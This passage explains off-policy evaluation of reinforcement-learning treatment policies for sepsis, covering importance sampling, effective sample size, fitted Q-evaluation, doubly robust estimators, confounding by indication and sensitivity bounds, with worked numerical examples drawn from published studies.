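For the timing entry, a program can check every row to confirm that no measurement in the state is later than the start of the treatment recorded as the response to it. Passing this test rules out leaked information but not reversal, so the study should also count the readings and responses that share a window.

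Researchers should also report which patients they excluded. To compare step lengths on the same patients, Sun and Tang kept only records that covered at least 8 hours, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced selection bias. Such a rule is most likely to exclude patients who die or recover very quickly. For testing, Zhao recommends holding out data from a later period or a different hospital, because a random split puts the same institution and its habits in both the training and test data.

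Gottesman and colleagues want clinicians to review every stage of the process, not only the final policy. To check the training table, researchers could print the original events for a few dozen patients next to the rows made from them and ask an intensive care doctor to read both. The doctor would notice at once if insulin appeared to be raising a patient's glucose.

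## Estimating a policy's effect from past records

Even a perfectly constructed dataset of past records lacks the outcomes of treatments that patients did not receive. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate a new policy's value despite this gap. Researchers can reweight the recorded outcomes so that some patients count more than others, or they can train a model to predict the outcomes of the treatments the policy would have chosen. Some estimators combine the two approaches.

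### Reweighting past patients

Importance sampling is the reweighting approach. It starts from the probability of a patient's whole history. As before, π is the new policy's probability of choosing an action and μ is the doctors'. Under the new policy, a history has the probability

P = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The p terms describe which patients arrive and how they respond to treatment. The formula for the doctors' policy is the same, with μ in place of π. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels every p, because a patient's response depends on the dose and not on who chose it. The result is the importance weight:

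w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

A history with a weight of 3 would occur three times as often under the new policy as under the doctors, so researchers count that patient three times. For N patients with total rewards R₁ to R_N, the estimated value of the policy is

V̂ = (1/N) Σₙ wₙRₙ

This method needs no model of how sepsis develops. It is also unbiased, meaning its errors would average out to zero over many samples. This holds only if doctors sometimes took each action the policy might take, the researchers know μ, and the state contains everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

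With clustered states, researchers estimate μ by dividing the number of times doctors took an action in a state by the number of times patients were in that state. With continuous measurements, they train a classifier to predict the doctor's choice. Errors in small probabilities matter most because μ is in the denominator of the weight. If doctors give a dose to 2 percent of similar patients and the classifier estimates 1 percent, the weight doubles, and five such errors in one patient's history multiply it by 32.

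In *Position*, a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) found larger errors at lower probabilities in sepsis data. This is partly built into their error measure, cross-entropy, which rises as the probability assigned to the recorded action falls. They also tried calibration, which adjusts a classifier's probabilities to match observed frequencies. This pushed more of the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and increased the largest weights.

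Large weights are a problem even when μ is exactly right. Suppose doctors give a vasopressor to 20 percent of patients in some state and the new policy would give it to 80 percent. Each step with the drug multiplies a patient's weight by 4, and each step without it multiplies the weight by 0.25. After 13 steps, a patient who always received the drug has a weight of 4¹³, or about 67 million. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether the sample includes such a patient, so its variance is very high.

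Weighted importance sampling reduces the variance by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V̂ = Σₙ wₙRₙ / Σₙ wₙ

The result is a weighted average of recorded outcomes, so it cannot fall outside their range. Tang and Wiens (2021) note in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this version is biased but consistent, meaning the bias disappears as the number of patients grows. The bias can be large when there are few informative patients.

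Per-decision versions multiply the reward at each step only by the ratios up to that step, since later treatment cannot affect an earlier reward. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), a paper on treatment policies for intensive care, uses a weighted version and notes that it can reduce variance in long histories. This helps little in the standard sepsis formulation, where the only reward comes at the last step and is multiplied by every ratio.

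### How many patients an estimate uses

Many learned policies are deterministic, meaning they recommend exactly one action in each state. The probability π is then 1 for that action and 0 for all others, so a patient gets a weight of zero if the doctor chose a different action even once.

Suppose every patient has 13 steps, and a deterministic policy agrees with the doctors 70 percent of the time, independently at each step. The policy would match the doctors at every step for 0.7¹³, or about 1 percent, of patients. In a test group of 3,855 patients, about 37 would contribute to the estimate. With 90 percent agreement the number would be about 980, and with 50 percent it would probably be zero or one.

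Patients with longer stays are less likely to remain in the estimate, because their treatment must match the policy at every step. At 70 percent agreement per step, a patient with 4 steps has a 24 percent chance of matching throughout, about 300 times the 0.08 percent chance for a patient with 20 steps. An estimate for all sepsis patients may therefore rest largely on those who recovered or died within a day.

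Gottesman and colleagues use the term "effective sample size" in their 2018 paper for the number of patients with non-zero weights. The usual formula, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, is different:

ESS = (Σₙ wₙ)² / Σₙ wₙ²

If 25 patients have equal non-zero weights and all others have zero, both definitions give 25. If one of the 25 instead has a weight of 100 and the other 24 have a weight of 1, the count is still 25 but the formula gives 1.5. The formula never gives more than the count, so reporting the number of non-zero weights can make the sample look larger.

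Either number gives a rough idea of precision. With 25 equally weighted patients and a mortality of 21 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 16 percentage points. With 167 patients it is about 6 points, and with 3,855 it is 1.3. A new dosing policy that lowered mortality from 21 to 18 percent would be a major advance, but an estimate based on 25 or even 167 patients could not detect it.

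Researchers often soften a deterministic policy before evaluating it. In the usual method, described by Tang and Wiens, the recommended action gets a probability of 1 − ε and the other actions share ε equally, with ε typically set to 0.01. Every patient then has a non-zero weight, but this adds little usable data. With 25 actions, each alternative has a probability of about 0.0004, so each time a clinician's action differs from the recommended one, the numerator of the patient's weight falls by a factor of roughly 2,400. The count of non-zero weights rises to 3,855, but the effective sample size from Kish's formula may barely change.

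Gottesman and colleagues suggest a more substantial change, evaluating policies that actually offer several options. A doctor would see a few possible treatments, each with a level of confidence, and choose among them. More past patients would then have received one of the suggested treatments, and the doctor would keep some discretion.

The effective sample size can be far smaller than the number of patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.0 for both a random policy and a neural network policy tested on 500 held-out patients. The study scales the weights to average 1, so no weight can exceed 500, and the largest weight for the neural network policy was 499.9. A weighted estimate for that policy would essentially be one patient's outcome. The problem also occurs in large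 databases. A stroke registry analysis, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), had an effective sample size of 93.6 from 44,894 patients.

### Predicting outcomes instead

In model-based estimation, researchers use the records to model how patients change after each action and what reward follows. They then simulate patients under the new policy and average their total rewards. The AI Clinician's table of transition probabilities is one such model. Researchers can fit the model to every recorded step, including steps from patients whose doctors later chose different actions from the policy's, so the estimate has much lower variance than one from importance sampling.

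Estimates from a model fitted to past records can be biased. If only two patients in some state received a certain dose and both survived, a simple model estimates that the dose is perfectly safe. A learning algorithm selects the actions with the highest estimated values, so it tends to build its policy around such lucky cases. If researchers then evaluate the policy with the same model, they count the luck as a benefit. Errors also accumulate, because each simulated step starts from the state predicted by the previous one.

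Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids simulating patients. It estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward for a patient who is in state s, receives action a, and is then treated according to the policy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set Q₀ to zero everywhere.
2. For each row of the table, with state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, calculate the target y = r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Qₖ(s′, a′), where the sum runs over the possible next actions a′.
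3. Train a model to predict y from s and a. This model is Qₖ₊₁.
4. Return to step 2 for a set number of rounds, then average the final predictions over the patients' first states, using the policy's actions.

When the only reward comes at the end, the model learns only about final decisions in the first round. The second round adds the decisions just before them, and so on. A patient record with 20 decisions takes 20 rounds, and errors in each round carry over to the next.

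FQE does not use μ, and it has no weights that could become extremely large. But the target in step 2 includes the value of the policy's own action in the next state. If doctors never took that action there, the model has to extrapolate, and its output does not show this. A reweighting method would at least show zero or extreme weights, so calculating the weights is useful even when FQE supplies the main result. Any distortion in the table also affects FQE's estimates, and FQE was the method that overestimated returns on binned data in the insulin simulation.

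### Combining predictions with weights

Doubly robust estimators start with a model's prediction and use importance weights to correct it. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe the correction as an estimate of the model's bias. Working backwards from the last step, the estimate is

V_DR(sₜ) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + γV_DR(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

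where V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions and ρₜ is the ratio π/μ at that step. The bracket measures how far the model was wrong about what happened next.

Suppose a policy makes a single decision, whether to give a drug. Doctors gave the drug to 20 of 100 similar patients at random, and the new policy would give it to all 100. The model predicts 90 percent survival with the drug, but only 16 of the 20 treated patients (80 percent) survived. Each treated patient has a ratio of 1/0.2 = 5, and the others have a ratio of 0. The model predicted 18 survivors among the 20, so the correction is 5 × (16 − 18)/100, or −10 percentage points. This lowers the estimate to 80 percent, the same as the treated patients' survival rate.

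If the model had predicted 80 percent, the correction would be zero even with the wrong weights. The method is called doubly robust because only the model or μ needs to be right. But if the model predicts 90 percent and the researchers also underestimate μ as 10 percent, the ratio is 10, the correction is −20 points, and the estimate is 70 percent, as far from 80 as the uncorrected prediction. Over many steps, such errors multiply. The weighted version, which normalises the ratios, limits the variance but introduces some bias.

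| Estimator | What researchers have to model | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | The doctors' policy | None if μ is right | Often extreme |
| Weighted importance sampling | The doctors' policy | Shrinks as the sample grows | Lower, but high in long histories |
| Model-based | How patients change and what reward follows | Depends on the model's errors | Low |
| FQE | The future reward for each state and action | Depends on the model's errors and on extrapolation | Usually low |
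| Doubly robust | The doctors' policy and the future reward | Small if either part is right | Depends on the weights |

All five need enough patients who received the actions in question, and a state that includes every confounder.

### What happened with real sepsis records

Gottesman and colleagues tested these methods on their sepsis cohort. They sorted the measurements into 750 clusters and randomly assigned 80 percent of the patients to a training set and the rest to a test set. They learned a policy from the training set and estimated its value on the test set with four versions of importance sampling, two of them doubly robust. They also calculated a model-based value from the training data. They repeated this 50 times with new random divisions.

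The unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude, clearly outside the possible range of −100 to 100. The weighted estimates were plausible, but normalisation guarantees that whatever the quality of the data. Gottesman and colleagues regard the unweighted results as a warning that the weighted ones may also be unreliable.

The model-based estimate varied little but was far too optimistic. A value of 50 means that nobody dies. The paper discusses a model-based value of 70, which would also require patients to leave intensive care in about half the usual time.

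Each test set contained 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps for the whole cohort. To find out how much of this was due to the learned policy, the researchers also built the deterministic policy closest to the doctors, which always chooses their most common action in each state. That policy matched only 167 patients throughout their stays, which averaged 6 steps. Doctors treat patients in the same cluster differently, so no deterministic policy can match all the doctors for long.

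The researchers then compared the learned policy with the doctors' own policy, random dosing, and never giving fluid or vasopressors. The weighted doubly robust estimator, which relies partly on the overoptimistic model, favoured the learned policy, though the estimates overlapped too much for a firm conclusion. With the weighted per-decision estimator, which uses no such model, the learned policy's advantage disappeared and never giving either treatment ranked highest.

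That absurd result arises because, under the no-treatment policy, only patients who received neither fluid nor vasopressors have non-zero weights. Doctors leave patients untreated when they are not very ill, so these patients had low mortality. The estimator used their mortality as its estimate of what everyone's mortality would be without treatment.

In an invented cohort of 1,000 patients, half are severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors treat every severe patient and half of the mild ones, which leaves 250 untreated patients, all mild, of whom 5 percent die. Each has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, for a total of 500. The weighted estimator divides by this total and predicts that 5 percent of the whole cohort would die without treatment, although the records include no untreated severe patients. The average weight before normalisation is a sign of this gap, because it should be close to 1 but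 is only 0.5 when half the cohort has no untreated counterpart. Dividing by the total reduces the variance but also hides that sign.

Gottesman and colleagues conclude that researchers should always examine the distribution of the weights. Their experiment suggests that researchers should also examine the patients with the largest weights, since the average stay of 3.7 steps shows how unusual the remaining sample was.

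### Plots of mortality against dose disagreement

Some studies use a plot instead of these estimators. For each patient, researchers subtract the dose given from the dose the policy recommended, then plot mortality against the difference. If the curve is U-shaped with its lowest point at zero, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations, which looks like evidence in the policy's favour. The AI Clinician study reported this kind of association.

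Gottesman and colleagues drew this plot for their learned policy and got a convincing U-shaped curve. The random policy and the no-treatment policy also produced U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

The no-treatment policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the size of its disagreement with the doctor equals the dose the doctor gave. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with disagreement, even though following the policy would mean withholding treatment from everyone.

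The other policies show nearly the same pattern because the quartile dose levels are so uneven. Suppose the four non-zero levels have typical doses of 1, 3, 8 and 60 units. A patient who received 60 units has a disagreement of 60 if the policy recommended nothing, 59 if it recommended the lowest level, and 52 if it recommended the second highest. These points are close together on an axis that runs to 60, so a policy's plot looks almost the same as the no-treatment plot unless the policy recommends the top level.

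Equal-width dose levels would reduce this effect, but they would put nearly all patients in the lowest levels and leave very little data on the sickest. Gottesman and colleagues advise against such plots in general. They prefer to have expert clinicians check whether the recommendations are believable and compare them with the medical literature.

### Choosing among candidate policies

Developers usually train many policies and have to pick one. For this purpose, an estimator only needs to put the candidates in roughly the right order, even if its values are wrong. Tang and Wiens tested this in a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate each policy's true value. The simulated patients have four vital signs and may have diabetes. The available treatments are antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. Patients die if three or more vital signs are abnormal, and go home once all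 are normal and treatment has stopped.

Researchers trained 96 policies with different neural network settings on 10,000 simulated patients and evaluated them on another 10,000, repeating the experiment ten times. They measured how well each estimator's ranking of the policies matched the true ranking, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Estimator | Average rank correlation with true values |
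|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Model-based | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |

FQE ranked the policies most accurately, but it took much more computation because it needs a new series of models for each candidate. The doubly robust estimator did worse than either of its components, and using it to choose a policy sometimes led to one far below the best. The model-based estimator gave nearly every policy a value close to zero, which was too low, whereas the model in Gottesman and colleagues' experiment gave values that were too high. A developer therefore cannot assume in advance whether a model's estimates will be too high or too low.

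The values that the learning algorithm predicted during training were the least useful, with rank correlations below 0.3. A high predicted value from training is therefore very weak evidence that a policy is good.

All the estimators were good enough to produce a shortlist, since their top five nearly always included a policy close to the best. Tang and Wiens therefore recommend using importance sampling to discard weak candidates and FQE to choose among the rest. With a shortlist of 24, this combination did slightly better than FQE alone and required less computation.

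The main experiment favored FQE, so these results are not a general endorsement of it. The doctors chose treatments at random, which gave FQE ample data on every action in the states patients reached, and the simulated records contained every relevant variable. Random treatment also disadvantages importance sampling, because a deterministic policy would agree with a doctor who picks randomly among eight options only one time in eight. A policy that resembles real practice would match real doctors' choices far more often. The ranking also compares the 96 policies only with each other, so the best of them may still be worse than the doctors.

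### Policies that should fail

Luo and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on real records. They evaluated ten policies by nine measures in 13 patient groups, with three reward functions and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Four policies came from reinforcement learning, one was a neural network trained to imitate the doctors, and five were deliberately naive, such as giving random doses, no drugs, or the maximum dose to everyone.

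No algorithm was consistently best. Deep Q-learning won most often when the reward was based on an early warning score, and conservative Q-learning when it was based on survival. When the reward was based on organ failure, the imitation network beat all four reinforcement learning policies. Counting wins ignores the size of the differences, but the individual scores are more troubling.

The early warning reward subtracts up to one point per step for abnormal vital signs and another point for death, so values are negative and closer to zero is better. The doctors' actual average was −4.39. The estimates for some of the other policies were:

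| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Imitation of the doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-learning | −3.79 | −0.14 |

Weighted importance sampling gave random doses a higher estimated value than the doctors' doses. The doubly robust estimator gave every policy a much higher value than the doctors', including the policy of giving everyone the maximum dose. The imitation policy is an especially useful check because its value should be close to the doctors' actual result. Importance sampling came reasonably close, but the doubly robust estimate was off by about 4 points on a scale where the doctors' total loss was 4.39. The doubly robust figure for deep Q-learning is therefore not good evidence that it would help patients.

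A study that reported only the last row would look impressive, so Luo and colleagues want every study to include naive policies and an imitation policy. If random treatment appears to outperform doctors, the estimator is unreliable for those data. Luo and colleagues also found that conservative Q-learning beat imitation by most measures among patients whose risk was falling quickly but erratically, which they see as a sign that reinforcement learning may suit particular groups. With 12 subgroups and so many measures, some results like this would occur by chance, so this one needs confirmation in other data.

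*Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025), a follow-up on insulin dosing in intensive care, uses naive policies to select an estimator before evaluating the learned policies. This test rules out the worst estimators. Passing it is weaker evidence than failing it, because an estimator may correctly rate random insulin dosing as dangerous and still fail to distinguish between two sensible doses.

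### What a study should report

Gottesman and colleagues argue that researchers should still evaluate policies on old records despite these failures. They compare refusing to do so to telling a doctor to learn only from personal experience and never from colleagues. They argue that sloppy results are unethical, but that it is "also unethical to not leverage data that could improve patient health." They think existing records are well suited to suggesting small changes to current practice for further study. This position is reasonable, partly because a policy close to current practice leaves more patients in the effective sample. It supports using the records to decide what to test next, which requires less certainty than treating patients based on an estimate.

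Zhao asks for results from at least two families of estimators where feasible. Weighted importance sampling and its per-decision version would be a weak check on each other because they depend on the same ratios. Combining a method that reweights patients with one that predicts outcomes would be more informative. Zhao considers disagreement between estimators a result in itself and objects to reporting only the estimate most favourable to the new policy.

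Zhao wants researchers to report their estimates with the effective sample size, the share of decisions without reliable support in the data, and a measure of how far the policy departs from the doctors' practice. Researchers should also state which definition of effective sample size they use and show the largest weights.

Confidence intervals are essential, but a small effective sample can make them misleading. Researchers often compute them with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing patients and measures how much the estimate changes. Suppose 25 patients match the policy and all of them survived. Every bootstrap sample also contains only survivors, so the interval for mortality runs from 0 to 0 percent. If the 25 patients are equally weighted, a standard calculation gives an upper limit of about 11 percent.

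The final evaluation also needs data that wasn't used to choose the policy. The AI Clinician team used lower confidence bounds to select one of 500 candidate policies. If 500 policies were equally good and their estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest estimate would on average be about 15 points too high. The errors of real candidates are correlated, which reduces this bias, and a lower confidence bound penalises noisy estimates, but some bias remains. A separate test set removes it, as long as researchers use the set only once and don't return to adjust the policy.

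Zhao recommends comparing a policy with observed practice, simple rules and recognised clinical standards. Many studies compare a new algorithm only with other algorithms, which cannot show whether any of them improves on a basic treatment protocol. The random and maximum-dose policies instead test the estimator.

### Evaluating again as data arrive

Hospitals add new patients every day, so a team with an inconclusive result will want to check again in a few months. Bongers, of the Dutch research institute CWI, points out that repeated checking invalidates ordinary confidence intervals. A 95 percent interval has a 5 percent chance of missing the true value when researchers check once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If they check repeatedly and stop when the result is favourable, they have several chances to be misled. With five equally spaced checks of accumulating data, the chance that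 at least one interval misses the true value is about 14 percent.

A confidence sequence lets researchers check their results as often as they like and stop whenever they choose. It gives an interval for every sample size, and the probability that even one of them misses the true value is below 5 percent. At any given sample size, the interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval.

Bongers has derived such sequences for off-policy evaluation and tested them in a simple grid game. Ordinary intervals missed the true value more often as looks at the data accumulated, while the sequences' error rate stayed within its limit. The work is still in progress, and the guarantee is approximate and depends on large samples, which is a serious limitation when 3,855 patients provide an effective sample of 25. The guarantee covers repeated looks at the data, but not missing confounders or actions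 that doctors never tried.

### When estimators agree

If a study does all of this, and importance sampling, FQE and a doubly robust estimator give nearly the same value, some errors become less likely. A badly estimated μ would affect importance sampling but not FQE, and a poor outcome model would do the reverse. Zhao therefore accepts agreement as a diagnostic, but not as a reason to ignore the assumptions the methods share.

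Some agreement is also automatic. A doubly robust estimator that uses FQE's predictions will stay close to FQE whenever the corrections are small.

The estimators can all produce the same wrong estimate. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, half severely ill and half mildly ill, and their records do not show how ill each one was. A drug reduces mortality from 40 to 30 percent in severe patients and from 10 to 5 percent in mild ones. Doctors can see who is severely ill, and they give the drug to 400 of the 500 severe patients and 100 of the 500 mild ones.

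Of the 500 patients who received the drug, 120 severe and 5 mild patients die, a mortality of 25 percent. Of the 500 who did not, 40 severe and 40 mild patients die, a mortality of 16 percent. The records do not include severity, so all the patients look alike and half of them were treated. Importance sampling therefore gives every treated patient a weight of 2 and estimates 25 percent mortality if everyone received the drug. FQE and an outcome model trained on the treated patients give the same estimate. The doubly robust correction is zero because the model matches the observed mortality exactly. For a policy of never giving the drug, all four methods estimate 16 percent.

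Mortality would actually be 17.5 percent if everyone were treated and 25 percent if no one were, so the drug would save 75 of these 1,000 patients. Yet withholding it comes out better under all the estimators. More records of the same kind would only narrow the confidence intervals around the wrong answer, because they would still omit how ill each patient was when the doctor decided whether to treat.

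## Confounding between illness severity and treatment

Missing information about severity can hide a drug's benefit or create an apparent effect where none exists. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, a high dose makes no difference to survival. Half the patients are severely ill, with a mortality of 40 percent, and half are mildly ill, with a mortality of 10 percent. Doctors give the high dose to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones.

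| | Deaths with the high dose | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe patients | 32 of 80 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild patients | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 34 of 100 (34%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

The dose has no effect in either group, yet overall mortality is twice as high among the patients who received it. Severity is a *confounder* because it influences both the treatment and the outcome. Epidemiologists call this pattern confounding by indication, since the reason for giving the treatment is also a reason to expect a bad outcome. An algorithm that could not tell the two groups apart would learn to withhold the high dose from everyone. The estimated mortality under that policy would be 16 percent, but the true figure would be 25 percent, as under any other policy for this dose.

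If the state includes severity, importance sampling removes the bias. Each severe patient on the high dose counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each mild one 1/0.2 = 5 times. The 34 deaths become 32 × 1.25 + 2 × 5 = 50 out of 200, or 25 percent. Reweighting the patients who did not get the high dose also gives 25 percent.

### States that mix sicker and healthier patients

The state can omit severity even when the database contains it. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, trained a policy on 21,189 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. They found that the learned policy tends to undertreat when sicker and healthier patients share a state. The healthier patients receive less treatment and survive more often, so the algorithm chooses the lower dose for everyone in that state.

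Liu and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing doses within states. In the 15 states with the most septic shock, patients in shock received much more vasopressor than other patients in the same state, so the doctors were distinguishing between patients whom the algorithm treated as identical. Liu and colleagues then clustered the patients again using canonical correlation analysis, which weights the measurements by how closely they track treatment, diagnosis and survival, and the gap in doses narrowed.

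Other researchers could easily repeat this check, but the study's methods produce part of the improvement. The study's definition of septic shock requires that the patient has received vasopressors, so some gap was inevitable, and the researchers fitted the new weighting to the doctors' doses, which would narrow that gap. The check also cannot detect confounding by unrecorded variables.

Some confounding probably remained after the second clustering. The estimated value of the doctors' policy did not differ significantly from that of giving every patient no vasopressors and the lowest fluid level. The algorithm also classified 69.9 percent of the doctors' choices as suboptimal with 99 percent confidence, but that confidence came from bootstrapping, which cannot reveal a bias that every sample shares. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that doctors who have information the algorithm lacks may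 achieve better outcomes than their estimated value suggests, because the calculation treats their choices within a state as random.

### When earlier treatment changes later severity

Adjusting for severity becomes harder when there are several decisions. In another invented group of 200 patients, half receive early fluid at random. By noon, 20 of the 100 patients who received it are severely ill, compared with 60 of the 100 who did not. Mortality is again 40 percent in severe patients and 10 percent in mild ones, so early fluid lowers overall mortality from 28 to 16 percent. At noon, doctors give a vasopressor, which has no effect, to 80 percent of the severe patients and 20 percent of the mild ones.

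Without adjustment for severity at noon, mortality is 32 percent with the vasopressor and 14 percent without it, so the drug wrongly appears to increase deaths. Comparing only patients who were equally ill at noon correctly estimates the vasopressor's effect but makes early fluid appear to have done nothing. Fluid saved lives by preventing severe illness, and comparing equally ill patients hides that benefit. The analysis therefore has to adjust for severity at noon when estimating the vasopressor's effect, but not when estimating the fluid's.

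Importance weights can do both, because the ratio for each decision uses only what the doctor knew at that point. To evaluate a policy of early fluid and no vasopressor, researchers use the 4 severe and 64 mild patients treated that way. Each severe patient has a weight of 2 × 5 = 10 and each mild one a weight of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. The weighted mortality is 16 percent, which is correct.

This works only if the record contains every confounder at every decision. The formal assumption is *sequential ignorability*, also called no unmeasured confounding:

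Aₜ ⟂ (all potential future states and rewards) | Hₜ

Here Aₜ is the doctor's action, Hₜ is the recorded history up to that point, and ⟂ means "is independent of". The potential states and rewards are those that would follow under each possible course of treatment. The condition requires the doctor's choice to be unrelated, among patients with identical records, to how they would fare under any treatment. This can hold when the choice depends on habit or on who is working that night, but it usually fails when the choice depends on how ill the patient looks, unless someone recorded that impression.

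In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) say that observational data almost always violate this assumption when the rule behind the decisions is unknown. Their medical example is undiagnosed heart failure, which complicates sepsis and can delay its recognition, and therefore the first antibiotics. Emergency patients often have no previous record at the hospital, so an analyst may never learn that they had the condition.

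### Why the records cannot settle the question

Without the severity column, the opening example shows only that 34 of the 100 patients who received the high dose died, as did 16 of the 100 who did not receive it. The dose might have killed 18 people, or doctors might have given a harmless dose to sicker patients, and the records are not enough to tell which.

This is why Gottesman and colleagues want clinicians to confirm that no confounder is missing, which they call a substantial task even for one decision and harder for a sequence. A clinician's answer is useful evidence but not proof. Namkoong and colleagues point out that doctors rely on what they see, on conversations with patients, and on rules of thumb that are hard to quantify. A doctor may not be able to list everything that influenced a choice made in seconds, but may find it easier to say what is missing from a particular patient's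 chart.

Counterfactual trajectories can help researchers choose which charts to review. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) simulates what would have happened to a particular patient under another policy, given what did happen. If a model predicts 60 percent survival with treatment A and 80 percent with treatment B, an ordinary simulation would give a patient who received A and died an 80 percent chance of surviving with B. This ignores the evidence that the patient did badly with A.

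Their method treats each outcome as the result of known probabilities and unseen random noise. It finds the noise values that fit a patient's recorded death with treatment A, then reuses them to simulate treatment B. Of every 100 such patients, 40 die with A and 20 with B, and in this model everyone who dies with B would also die with A. A patient who died with A would therefore have had a 50 percent chance of surviving with B. Researchers repeat the calculation at each step to construct a complete alternative hospital stay.

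They can then give clinicians the charts of patients for whom the model predicts the largest improvements. If the model predicts that a patient who died would have gone home, a clinician might find that the family had asked for comfort care only, which the model's state did not include. The evaluation would then need that information.

The 50 percent figure depends on an assumption that no data can confirm, because no patient receives both treatments at the same moment. A model that treated each patient's luck under B as unrelated to their luck under A would fit the same records but predict 80 percent. If confounding has distorted the survival probabilities, the trajectories will be wrong too. The trajectories can help people discover a missing variable, but they do not correct for it.

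### How much hidden confounding a result can withstand

Instead of assuming that hidden confounding is absent, researchers can assume that it has a limited strength and calculate the best and worst values the policy could have. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. Namkoong and colleagues express the limit as a number, Γ (gamma). For any two actions a and a′, and any two values u and u′ of the hidden variable, they require

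[μ(a | h, u) / μ(a′ | h, u)] ÷ [μ(a | h, u′) / μ(a′ | h, u′)] ≤ Γ

where μ is the doctors' policy and h is the recorded history. For a yes-or-no treatment, this means that if two patients have identical records, the odds of treating one can be at most Γ times the odds of treating the other. A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding. In the opening example, the odds of a high dose were 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so Γ would have to be 16.

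Weak confounding can become severe when it affects every decision. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that has no effect. Half of the patients are certain to have a good outcome, the other half a bad one, and only the doctors can tell them apart. If Γ is 2, the doctors might treat 59 percent of the first group and 41 percent of the second at each step. After one decision, 59 percent of the treated patients have a good outcome, although only 50 percent would if everyone were treated. After 13 decisions, 99 percent of the patients treated at every step have a good outcome, compared with 1 percent of those never treated. Even if Γ is only 1.2, the figures after 13 decisions are 77 and 23 percent.

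Bounds that allow for hidden confounding at every step would usually be too wide to use. Namkoong and colleagues therefore calculate bounds that allow for it at only one known decision. They think this assumption is plausible for the first dose of antibiotics in sepsis if staff later follow protocols based on recorded measurements.

In a simple example, doctors gave a drug to half of a group of patients with identical records, and 80 percent of those treated survived. A new policy would treat everyone. If there is no hidden confounding, its estimated survival is also 80 percent. With Γ = 2, a crude lower bound divides every patient's weight by 2 and gives 40 percent.

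The crude bound is too pessimistic because the survival of the treated half is already known, and the only unknown is how the untreated half would have fared with the drug. In the worst case allowed by Γ = 2, the odds of death in that half would be twice as high, with 40 rather than 20 deaths for every 80 survivors. Survival would then be 67 percent in that half and 73 percent in the whole group. For patients with many different histories, the researchers obtain such bounds by training a prediction model with overestimates penalised Γ times as heavily as underestimates.

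In a sepsis simulator, one policy gave antibiotics at the start and another did not, and the first was better. A hidden variable influenced the doctors' first decision with a strength of Γ = 5. The new bounds distinguished the two policies up to Γ = 5.6, while the crude bounds already overlapped at 1.75, so only the new bounds would have supported the correct choice at the true level of confounding.

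The method is much less suitable for fluid and vasopressor dosing, where doctors reassess the patient every few hours and can act on unrecorded information each time. Namkoong and colleagues also found that estimation became difficult beyond about 10 steps, and sepsis stays average 13 steps in the standard formulation.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) allows hidden confounding at every decision but requires that the hidden variable not respond to earlier treatment. A patient's income or attitude to risk might meet this condition, but hidden severity in sepsis does not, because treatment is meant to change severity. Kallus and Zhou warn that without such a restriction, the analysis might have to be "exponentially conservative".

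Their Γ also has a different meaning, so readers cannot compare its values directly with those in the other paper. It limits how far the odds of treatment for patients with a particular hidden characteristic can differ from the average odds for everyone with the same record. If doctors treat half of the patients with that record, Γ = 2 allows the probability of treatment to range from 33 to 67 percent. The odds for two of these patients could then differ by a factor of four, so Γ = 2 allows more confounding here than in the other method.

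The bounds of Kallus and Zhou are sharp: every value between them fits both the data and the assumptions, so narrowing them further would require more information or stronger assumptions. But the researchers tested the bounds only on a small random walk and a three-by-three grid with hidden wind. They recommend using such analyses to guide further investigation or a randomised trial rather than replace them. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) is a more recent example of related research.

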